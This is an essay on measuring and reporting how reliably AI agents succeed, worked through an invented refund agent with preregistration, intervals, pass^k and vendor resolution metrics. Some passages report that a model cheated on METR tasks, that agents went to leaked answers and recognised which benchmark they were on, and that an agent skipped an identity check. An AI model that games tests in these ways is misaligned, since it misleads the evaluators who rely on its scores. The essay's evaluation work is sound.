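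Even the newer medical checklists do not fully cover agents. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical research, follows two of these checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, and notes that neither has a dedicated item for the agent's scaffold or for an AI model that grades the answers. Either can change a success rate, so a developer that uses a medical checklist has to add items for both.

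### How well the medical rules have worked

The classic evidence of selective reporting comes from antidepressant trials. Drug companies seeking approval must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, the results of all their later-stage trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result.

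A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA counted 51% as successes. The published articles also overstated the drugs' effect by 32%. A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that most of the missing trials had appeared in articles that combined several trials. This hardly helped readers, because those articles rarely gave each trial's result on the original question.

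Reporting has improved since then. In an update with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's view, up from 11% for the older drugs, but the rest still went unreported or misreported. Journals also exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much as before. The newer trials were about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished, so the improvement cannot all be credited to registration.

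*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on a public registry before publication.

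Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had still been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones. This is the best reason to think that naming the outcome in advance made a difference.

Kaplan and Irvin say plainly that their before-and-after comparison does not establish that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care improved over the same years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Registration also went from none of the trials to all of them, so there are no unregistered trials from the later years to compare with, and the effect of registration cannot be isolated.

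Registration also does little if nobody compares the entry with the final article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies in 58. That count includes discrepancies in minor outcomes. Reporting was better for primary outcomes, 76% of which were reported correctly. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the trial researchers had not declared as new, more than five per trial.

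All five journals had endorsed CONSORT. The team sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

Broader reviews suggest that outcome switching is common but far from universal. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies in which a median of 31% of trials had changed their primary outcome. Prieto and colleagues report a similar share, 33%, from a study of 389 trials, and add that the trials with changes tended to report larger effects. Some of these changes had good scientific reasons, but readers can judge the reasons only if researchers disclose the change.

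Compliance with the US law on posting results has been poor as well. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had posted 41% on time and 64% at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors. In spring 2026 the FDA (2026) reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty, and estimated that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement.

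Sponsors disclose much more when they need something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials that companies used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. The companies posted results for 10% of the trials from before the 2007 law and for all 41 trials from after it.

The evidence on CONSORT is also encouraging but weak. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, which found that journals endorsing the checklist published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. Careful journals may be more likely to endorse it, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove CONSORT caused the difference.

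*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* found that the median trial report met 90% of the items in CONSORT's AI extension. But only 10 of the 65 reports mentioned using the checklist, so the checklist may have contributed little to this result. The algorithm version was one of the items researchers most often left out, and a buyer of an AI product needs it more than almost any other item.

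### A protocol for the refund agent

AI researchers have started to write similar checklists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist includes the exact version tested, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and any comparison between automated and human grading. It also includes what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong, and whether the company registered this beforehand. Most of these items would suit a report on a refund agent, but STREAM covers only the reporting, so a company could satisfy it with a thorough account of a bad test.

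*Evaluation Cards* (2026) puts more weight on timing and asks whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design before building it. Vaccaro offers a registration template for experiments with AI agents and wants conferences, journals and funders to make registration standard practice. That might work for academics, but a company can advertise a refund agent without going through a journal.

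A protocol is the document that fixes a test before it starts. For the refund agent, it could fit on one page.

| Item | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and retry rules, all frozen on a stated date, plus the version of any AI model that grades the results |
| Task source | Every refund request that reaches five named shops from 1 March, including those that software sends straight to staff |
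| Success definition | The decision and the amount match the shop's written policy, no employee worked on the case, and the customer does not reopen it within 30 days |
| Number of runs | The first 1,000 requests, with one run each |
| Exclusions | Only spam and exact duplicates; crashes and cases passed to staff count as failures |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 1,000 requests, or earlier if wrongly paid refunds exceed a set sum, and publish the result either way |
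| Where the protocol is lodged | A public registry that records the date, before 1 March |

The success definition plays the same role as the primary outcome in a clinical trial. The developer may also report how fast the agent was or how much customers liked it, but it cannot make one of those figures the headline result if the success rate is disappointing. The more precise the success rate it wants to claim, the more runs it needs.

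Exclusions deserve more care than they usually get because they can raise the reported success rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs crash and the agent resolves 855 of the other 950. A developer that excludes the crashes as "technical errors" can report 90%, while one that counts them has to report 85.5%. Customers whose refunds failed to arrive would not care whether a crash was the cause. A short flow diagram would make the exclusions clear by showing how many requests came in, how many the developer excluded and why, how many went to staff, and how many the agent resolved.

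The stopping rule prevents an easier manipulation, which is to watch the running score and end the test when it looks good. An agent that resolves 84% of requests in the long run has a slightly better than even chance of resolving at least nine of its first ten, so a developer without a stopping rule could often report at least 90% after only ten requests.

Filing the protocol is easy because free public registries exist. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its plan on the Open Science Framework and lists where the final analysis departed from it. A developer that doesn't want rivals to read its plan could publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone edits the text, then release the plan with the results. *PRML*, a small project, is working on tamper-evident records for AI tests.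 But a fingerprint alone would let a developer file 20 secret protocols and reveal only the one whose test went well, so the registry would also have to show how many protocols each company had filed.

A developer can easily test an agent in secret overnight and register the test the next day, and the registration date would not reveal that the test had already been run. Drug trials mostly avoid this problem because nobody can secretly run a large one overnight.

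The best defence is to test on something that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with researchers who try different models and settings until they get the result they want. Its full plan was registered on 25 March 2026 and then applied to models released afterwards, which the team could not have tried beforehand. The refund agent's protocol does the same with its requests. If it covers requests that arrive from 1 March and the developer lodges it in February, the developer can still practise on old requests but cannot find out the score in advance. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the developer followed the protocol.

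### Products that change every week

The obvious objection is that medical trials take years and agents change weekly. One trial in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, on blood pressure in people with diabetes, started in 2000 and reported results in 2010. A drug stays the same over such a period, but the refund agent might get a new model before it has received its first 1,000 requests. A result for a version no longer on sale is of limited use to a buyer.

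A developer can register a protocol once and rerun it on each new version, changing only the line that identifies the version. The study of models released after 25 March did this on a small scale. It fixed 11 configurations, its rules for excluding data and its measures, and then ran the same plan on six new models from several companies. Only the first model counted as the real test of the hypothesis, and the study labelled the other five exploratory.

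I find no good answer to the objection for a developer that tests by hand, but most of an agent test can run automatically.

Having people check whether each refund was correct is the expensive part. A developer could limit that cost by checking a random sample, provided it specifies in the protocol how it will draw the sample.

A protocol should be rerun on new requests, because once developers have seen which cases an agent failed, they will fix those cases, and the next score will rise even if the agent is no better at anything else. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system that writes personalised content, barred its developers from tuning a later version on the formal test set once it had been revealed and then presenting that set as fresh evidence. It also limited the number of changes they could make and recorded every failed attempt. For the refund agent, the protocol should fix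 the rule for collecting requests and use it to collect new ones for each version.

Weekly testing also brings back the problem of the 20 versions. A developer that runs the same fair test every week has 52 scores by the end of the year, and the best of them will overstate the agent's performance even more than the best of 20. The developer should publish all the scores and advertise the one for the version on sale.

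A small developer may not receive enough requests to test every week. It could test only after major changes, such as a new model or a new payment tool, but the protocol has to define "major" in advance. Otherwise the developer could call a change minor whenever it expected a bad score.

Sometimes the protocol will have to change, for instance if the agent starts to handle exchanges as well as refunds. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared it. The refund agent's developer could likewise file a dated amendment before the next test begins and keep the old protocol and its results available to buyers.

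## Measuring how reliably the agent succeeds

An agent can handle a live refund request only once, because the money has then left the shop. Testing on live requests therefore shows how often the agent succeeds, but not whether it would make the same decision if it got the same request again. To find that out, the developer has to copy a shop's systems into a test environment, where the agent can handle one request many times without moving real money.

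Suppose the refund agent's developer does this with 200 requests, running each one four times (these figures are invented too). The agent succeeds all four times on 160 of the requests and twice on each of the other 40. That makes 720 successes in 800 runs, or 90%, the figure in the advertisement.

### Building the test and checking the grading

The 200 tasks should be a random sample of real customer requests to shops, including rambling ones. Each task consists of the customer's message, the order records and the shop's refund policy. Since agents ask questions, the test also needs a simulated customer to answer them, usually another language model instructed on what the customer knows and wants.

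Success is best defined by the final state of the system the agent acts on. After each run, a program checks that the shop's database shows the right sum refunded on the right order and nothing else changed. τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers, grades refunds, booking changes and cancellations this way, according to the newsletter The Working Prototype. Grading the conversation would be less reliable, since an agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having issued one.

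A check of the final state can still pass an agent that should fail. If the policy rules out a refund, the correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that crashed at the first step would pass. The program should also check that the customer got an answer. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, but the agent would have made the same change for a thief who guessed a reference.

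Grading errors can matter more than any of this. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original 50 tasks lists faults including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on the 26 tasks at its highest effort setting, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page. Princeton reports a score of 51.6% for the same model on all 50. If both scores come from the same runs, the model passed about 34% of its runs on the 24 faulty tasks.

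The refund agent's developer should ask someone who knows the policy to read every task the agent fails and a sample of the tasks it passes. Errors in the answer key can cause incorrect work to pass as well as correct work to fail, so correcting only the failures will bias the score upward.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two other figures when they repeat each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k runs. The refund agent has a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of 80%, so its developer could quote 100%, 90% or 80% for the same 800 runs.

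pass@k is useful when someone can cheaply pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running the code. It is nearly useless for refunds, because the first attempt pays the money. pass^k tells a shop what share of its requests the agent gets right whenever it tries, which matters if two customers with the same broken kettle are to get the same answer.

The value of k has to appear beside either figure, because pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall as k increases. The refund agent succeeded in two of four runs on each of the 40 unsteady tasks, so the chance that two runs picked at random from one of those tasks both succeeded is one in six. Its pass^2 is therefore 80% plus a sixth of 20%, or about 83%.

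Very different agents can have the same average:

| Agent with a 90% average | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent: 160 tasks always succeed, 40 succeed half the time | 100% | 80% |
| 180 tasks always succeed, 20 always fail | 90% | 90% |
| Every task has a 90% chance of success on every run | almost 100% | about 66% |

Most shops should prefer the agent in the second row. If it always fails on gift card refunds, for example, the shop can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. This wouldn't work with the agent in the last row, because it is equally likely to fail on every request.

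### The margin of error

A different set of 200 requests would have given a slightly different average, so the developer should publish a margin of error. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests.

Treating the 800 runs as independent evidence is a mistake. The standard error, a measure of how much the average would vary from test to test, would then be √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 800), or 1.06 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 would give an interval of plus or minus 2.1 points.

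Four runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the correct calculation starts with one score per task, the share of its runs that succeeded. If 160 tasks score 1 and 40 score 0.5, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4²), or 0.2. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 1.41 points. The 95% interval is therefore plus or minus 2.8 points, roughly 87% to 93%.

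The error grows with the number of repeats. If the developer ran each task 40 times and saw the same pattern, the wrong method would give plus or minus 0.7 points, while the right one would still give plus or minus 2.8. With more runs, the developer learns more about these 200 requests but very little about the next request a shop receives. To halve the interval, the developer needs 800 tasks instead of 200.

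Even the correct interval accounts only for random variation in which requests the developer sampled. It doesn't account for errors in the answer keys or for differences between a buyer's customers and those in the test.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

All 800 runs used the customer's original wording and tools that worked. In a real shop, customers phrase the same complaint in many ways and payment systems time out. A time-out is especially risky because the payment may have gone through before the connection failed, in which case an agent that tries again pays twice.

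Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt to measure agent reliability. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and chose twelve measures across four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the same task ends the same way each time | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of its runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks |
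| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is its stated confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

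The consistency formula gives a score of 1 to a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 to one that succeeds half the time. The refund agent would score 0.8. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order, and how much its cost and running time vary.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average.

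They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was the 26 clean airline tasks. The other was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The protocol had these parts:

- Each agent attempted every task five times.
- Another model rewrote each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning.
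- The team made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and separately changed field names and date formats.
- After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.
- A language model, GPT-4o, read the records and looked for broken rules.

Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the study. Newer models improved on the airline tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages list a success rate of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81 for GPT-5.2, and 79.5% and 0.89 for its successor. On GAIA, reliability improved less. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 76.2% but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, according to Princeton University's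 *Provider* page for Google.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability is lagging behind accuracy. The separate measures support this better than the overall score does, because the overall score can vary only within a narrow range. The weakest agent, built on Claude 3 Haiku, still scores 0.69 overall, partly because its consistent failures give it an outcome consistency of 0.80.

The measures also depend more on accuracy than the paper suggests. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would get a predictability score of 0.83 if it succeeded on 80% of tasks, but 0.35 if it succeeded on 20%, although its confidence wouldn't help identify which tasks it had failed in either case. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows a similar result, with a success rate of 20.5% on the airline tasks and a predictability of 0.38.

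The separate measures are more useful to a buyer. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when questions were reworded. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77% of its normal success rate on reworded questions. Costs also varied a lot between successful attempts at the same GAIA task, so it is hard to budget for an agent from its average cost.

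Agents were often poor at telling their successes from their failures. The study measures this by how often an agent states higher confidence in a success than in a failure. Guessing would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, but Princeton University reports only 0.52 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A shop could not rely on an agent with such a low score to refer doubtful refunds to staff.

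The most common rule violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds. Recent models broke fewer rules overall, but GPT-5.5 still broke at least one on about 6% of the tasks. The safety measure scores severity rather leniently. The grading model is supposed to rate exposed personal data as "high", at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula counts that whole range as medium and gives it half the maximum weight.

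The airline results are also based on very little data. The paper reports five runs per task, but the dashboard's figures are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would round to it. Assuming three runs per task, its consistency score implies mixed results on five of the 26 tasks and success in every run on 18 or 19, so its pass^3 is about 70%. The 95% interval around 79.5% is roughly plus or minus 13 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.1% on the same tasks is no evidence that it is the better agent.

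The number of runs affects the consistency score too. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because so few runs rarely split evenly between success and failure. An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. It gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers independently noticed this, which they could do only because the formula was public, and the team corrected it.

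Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it. Developers often leave some randomness on to raise the success rate, so products may be less consistent than the agents they tested.

### Whether better agents make this unnecessary

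Reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with equal but imperfect success rates can fail in very different ways. Some people consider such a measure redundant because they think a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, where an agent is consistent because it always succeeds. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

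If an agent attempts each task four times and succeeds in 90% of runs on average, its pass^4, the share of tasks on which all four runs succeed, can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. With an average of 99%, pass^4 must be between 96% and 99%. Repeating tasks therefore becomes less informative as agents approach perfection, but at 90% it is well worth the money. Repeating tasks with the same neat wording doesn't measure robustness, because an agent could succeed on 99% of neatly written requests and still do badly on untidy ones.

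They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. A shop has no such reason to vary its refund decisions.

### Set-ups and leaks that change the score

An agent's success rate depends on the whole set-up, and changing the scaffold alone can change it greatly. Princeton University's *HAL* page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench, one of the tests on the university's agent leaderboard, with Anthropic's Claude Code as its scaffold than with the leaderboard's own. Part of the gain came from grading errors that the team corrected by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

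An agent's measured reliability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of such measurements, cites a June 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which scores changed with the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and attempts each model was allowed. If a developer allows its agent more tokens or attempts in testing than in the product it sells, the test scores do not describe that product.

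Even the company that hosts the model can affect how reliably an agent succeeds. OpenRouter, which routes requests to competing hosts, compares hosts of the same model on a later version of the airline test. According to its *τ²-Bench* page, OpenRouter uses the results to decide where to send traffic.

Leaked answers are harder to spot because the resulting successes look like skill. Princeton University's dashboard describes three leaks that the team found when it audited its GAIA set-up. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team closed all three leaks before publishing its final results. In December 2025, it had also withdrawn a set of airline results because the scaffold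 contained examples from the test itself, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

The refund agent's test could leak in much the same way. If the developer copies a shop's database after staff have dealt with a request, the order record may already show the refund they paid, and the agent could pass by copying it. The test must use the records as they were when the request arrived. The developer also has to keep the 200 requests out of the agent's instructions and memory.

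Anthropic shows how much of this a developer can disclose in a few lines. Beside its benchmark results for Claude Opus 5.5, it gives the effort setting and says that the model's safeguards were on. When the safeguards intervened, older Claude models completed the task, so some of the scores reflect a mixture of models. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives a standard error of 2.6 points, which readers must roughly double to get the margin on either side of the score for a 95% interval. It also says that, on that test, it used the effort setting that gave the highest score for Opus 5.5 and did the same for a rival model. Choosing settings this way slightly exaggerates the results, for the same reason as choosing the best of 20 versions, but readers can at least see that it happened.

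### Time horizons

Sellers of programming agents often advertise the length of the work instead of a success rate. Amazon, for example, advertises agents that run "for hours or days". The best-known measure of work length is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR.

METR first finds out how long skilled people take to complete each task, mostly by paying them to do it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%.

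The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of success threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report that tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*. A standard curve through those two points would put 90% success at roughly nine minutes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

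A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can work unattended. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

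Horizons have grown very quickly since then. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

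Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has had few tasks of that length. In its previous set, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. The November update added much longer tasks.

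Cheating can change the result even more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its 50% horizon depends on how METR scores those runs. METR (2026) estimates about 11 hours if it counts them as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The gap between these estimates is the strongest reason to set the rule on exclusions before the test starts.

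Critics mostly object to what people read into the figure. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most work. The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI, a research group, got a similar result when it gave six models some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

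METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Its tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a developer who quotes the time horizon of the model inside a refund agent discloses almost nothing about how reliably the agent handles refunds.

### What to publish with a success rate

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a first draft of a method for AI evaluations called TEVV-Athlon. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes its four stages as setting objectives, building evaluations that fit the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. This is sensible advice for planning a test, but the method as summarised there doesn't specify how many tasks to run or how to calculate an interval.

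Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence from the exact configuration in use. If the developer changes a prompt, tool or model, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet meet such conditions for agents in general, because a general agent may encounter any website, tool or instruction. Their doubt applies much less to a refund agent, because the shop's policy defines what counts as failure and its past requests show what the agent will face.

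Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the case to a person. The refund agent's protocol counts the same case as a failure, so the developer should publish the share of cases handed to staff separately. Otherwise, buyers may mistake cautious hand-overs for errors.

A published success rate needs at least the following beside it:

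- the version of the model and scaffold, the effort setting and any limit on time or tokens
- where the tasks came from, how many there were and how the developer chose them
- the definition of success, who or what checked it, and how many grading errors turned up
- the number of runs per task, with the average and pass^k
- a 95% interval calculated from tasks, not runs
- how crashes, hand-overs, cheating and excluded runs affected the score
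- results with reworded requests and failing tools
- the average cost of a run and how much it varied
- the steps taken to keep answers away from the agent
- the date of the test, and a link to the registered protocol

Most of this can go on a linked page, but a short statement has to appear next to the advertised figure. For the refund agent, it could read: "The agent resolved 90% of refund requests in a simulated shop (95% interval 87–93%; 200 past requests, four runs each). It resolved 80% of requests correctly in all four runs. Crashes and cases passed to staff count as failures."

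## Choosing which cases count and what to compare the agent with

A shop that has installed the refund agent can judge it by the shop's own records instead of the developer's simulated test. But the shop can calculate several different success rates from the same month of records, all arithmetically correct.

In this invented example, a shop receives 10,000 refund requests in a month. Its sorting software sends 2,000 of them, such as those involving large sums, straight to staff, and the agent attempts the other 8,000. The agent closes 6,800 without staff involvement and hands over the remaining 1,200. Within 30 days, customers come back with the same problem in 800 of the closed cases, which leaves 6,000 resolved.

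| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases that stayed closed | 6,000 ÷ 6,800 | 88% |
| Attempts closed | 6,800 ÷ 8,000 | 85% |
| Attempts resolved | 6,000 ÷ 8,000 | 75% |
| All requests closed | 6,800 ÷ 10,000 | 68% |
| All requests resolved | 6,000 ÷ 10,000 | 60% |

None of these reaches the advertised 90%, which the agent scored in a simulated shop. The 60% figure comes closest to measuring what "resolves 90% of requests" describes.

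The other rates can still be useful. A shop should use the 75% to judge how well the agent handles the requests that reach it. The 60% is better for deciding how many staff to keep, because staff still have to deal with 4,000 requests: the 2,000 that never reached the agent, the 1,200 it handed over and the 800 that came back. Even the 60% probably overstates the labour saved, because the agent has resolved most of the easy requests and the remaining 4,000 are likely to take longer than average.

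A developer can also raise the 75% without improving the agent by sending more hard requests to staff. Suppose the software sends staff another 1,000 requests, of which the agent would have resolved 300. The agent now resolves 5,700 of 7,000 attempts, or 81%, but the share of all requests it resolves falls to 57%. A success rate on attempts therefore means little unless the seller also gives the share of requests that the agent attempts.

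All five rates may also count wrongly paid refunds as successes, so the shop should check a sample of the 6,000 against its policy.

### What vendors count as a resolution

Sellers of customer-service agents use definitions that would put the same shop at different points in the table. Intercom counts a resolution when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". A reply such as "Ok thanks" counts as confirmation.

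Assumed resolutions include customers who got what they needed, but also customers who gave up or phoned the shop instead. Counting only confirmed resolutions would leave out the many satisfied customers who close the window without confirming. The best solution is to publish confirmed and assumed resolutions separately.

Intercom can also count a resolution when an employee took part in the chat. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a customer posting as bosbeest asked why staff would ever write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the problem. Intercom replied that it had described its rule wrongly at an event, and that a staff reply after Fin's answer does not by itself cancel the resolution, as long as the customer got an answer and did not ask for further help.

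Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* sets a much stricter standard. It defines an autonomous resolution as a request that the AI agent completes without human intervention, from working out what the customer wants to confirming the resolution with them. An assumed resolution would not qualify because the customer never confirmed it. Buyers should therefore not read an ordinary resolution rate as a rate of autonomous resolution, even when the same company uses both terms.

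Vendors also differ in how long they wait before they count a case. SparrowDesk, which sells a similar product, waits 24 hours after the AI's final reply, while Zendesk has waited 72 hours before counting an automated resolution. Suppose that 200 of the refund agent's 800 returning customers come back within 24 hours and another 300 come back between 24 and 72 hours. The agent's success rate on attempts would be 82.5% with a 24-hour window, 79% with a 72-hour window and 75% with the 30-day window. Refunds need a long window because a customer may not notice a missing payment until the next bank statement.

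Vendors sometimes change their definition while customers are using the product. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced two kinds of automated resolution. In a "contained" resolution, the AI agent handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. In a "verified" one, additional signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Only verified resolutions counted towards the automated resolution rate until 18 May 2026, when contained ones began to count too. The denominator is unchanged and includes conversations the agent passed to staff or in which it offered only small talk.

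A shop with 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would have seen its rate rise from 50% to 65%, with the same agent and customers. Zendesk warned its customers that the rate might rise, and said it would apply the new categories to conversations from up to two years back, so the dashboard should show no sudden jump. But a shop that compared its July dashboard with a report saved in April could easily mistake the effect of the new formula for an improvement in the agent.

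To its credit, Zendesk published both formulas and still bills only for verified resolutions. It also warns in *Automated resolution rate* that tools define "resolved" differently, which can inflate performance or hide gaps. In another article, Zendesk argues that a problem is not truly solved if the customer has to get in touch again. By that standard, the refund agent's 85% is a closure rate and should not be advertised as a resolution rate.

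The choice of unit also affects error rates. Intercom's figure of 99.9% beside Fin's "hallucination rate" presumably means that one answer in 1,000 contains a false statement. If a conversation has ten answers and the errors are independent, about 1% of conversations (1 − 0.999¹⁰) will contain at least one false statement. A shop that read the figure as a rate per conversation would underestimate the number of affected conversations by a factor of about ten.

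### Why the mix of cases matters

Two shops can use the same agent and the same definition and still get different rates, because their customers ask for different things. Suppose 5,000 of the refund agent's 8,000 attempts concern damaged goods, of which it resolves 84%, and 3,000 concern late returns, of which it resolves 60%. It then resolves 4,200 damaged-goods cases and 1,800 late returns, which add up to the 6,000 in the shop's records, or 75% of attempts. In a shop with 3,000 damaged-goods attempts and 5,000 late returns, the agent would resolve 2,520 and 3,000, or 69%.

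A buyer can do this calculation for its own shop only if the developer publishes a rate for each common type of request, which few developers do. An average across thousands of customers is much less informative, and it can change even if the agent stays the same.

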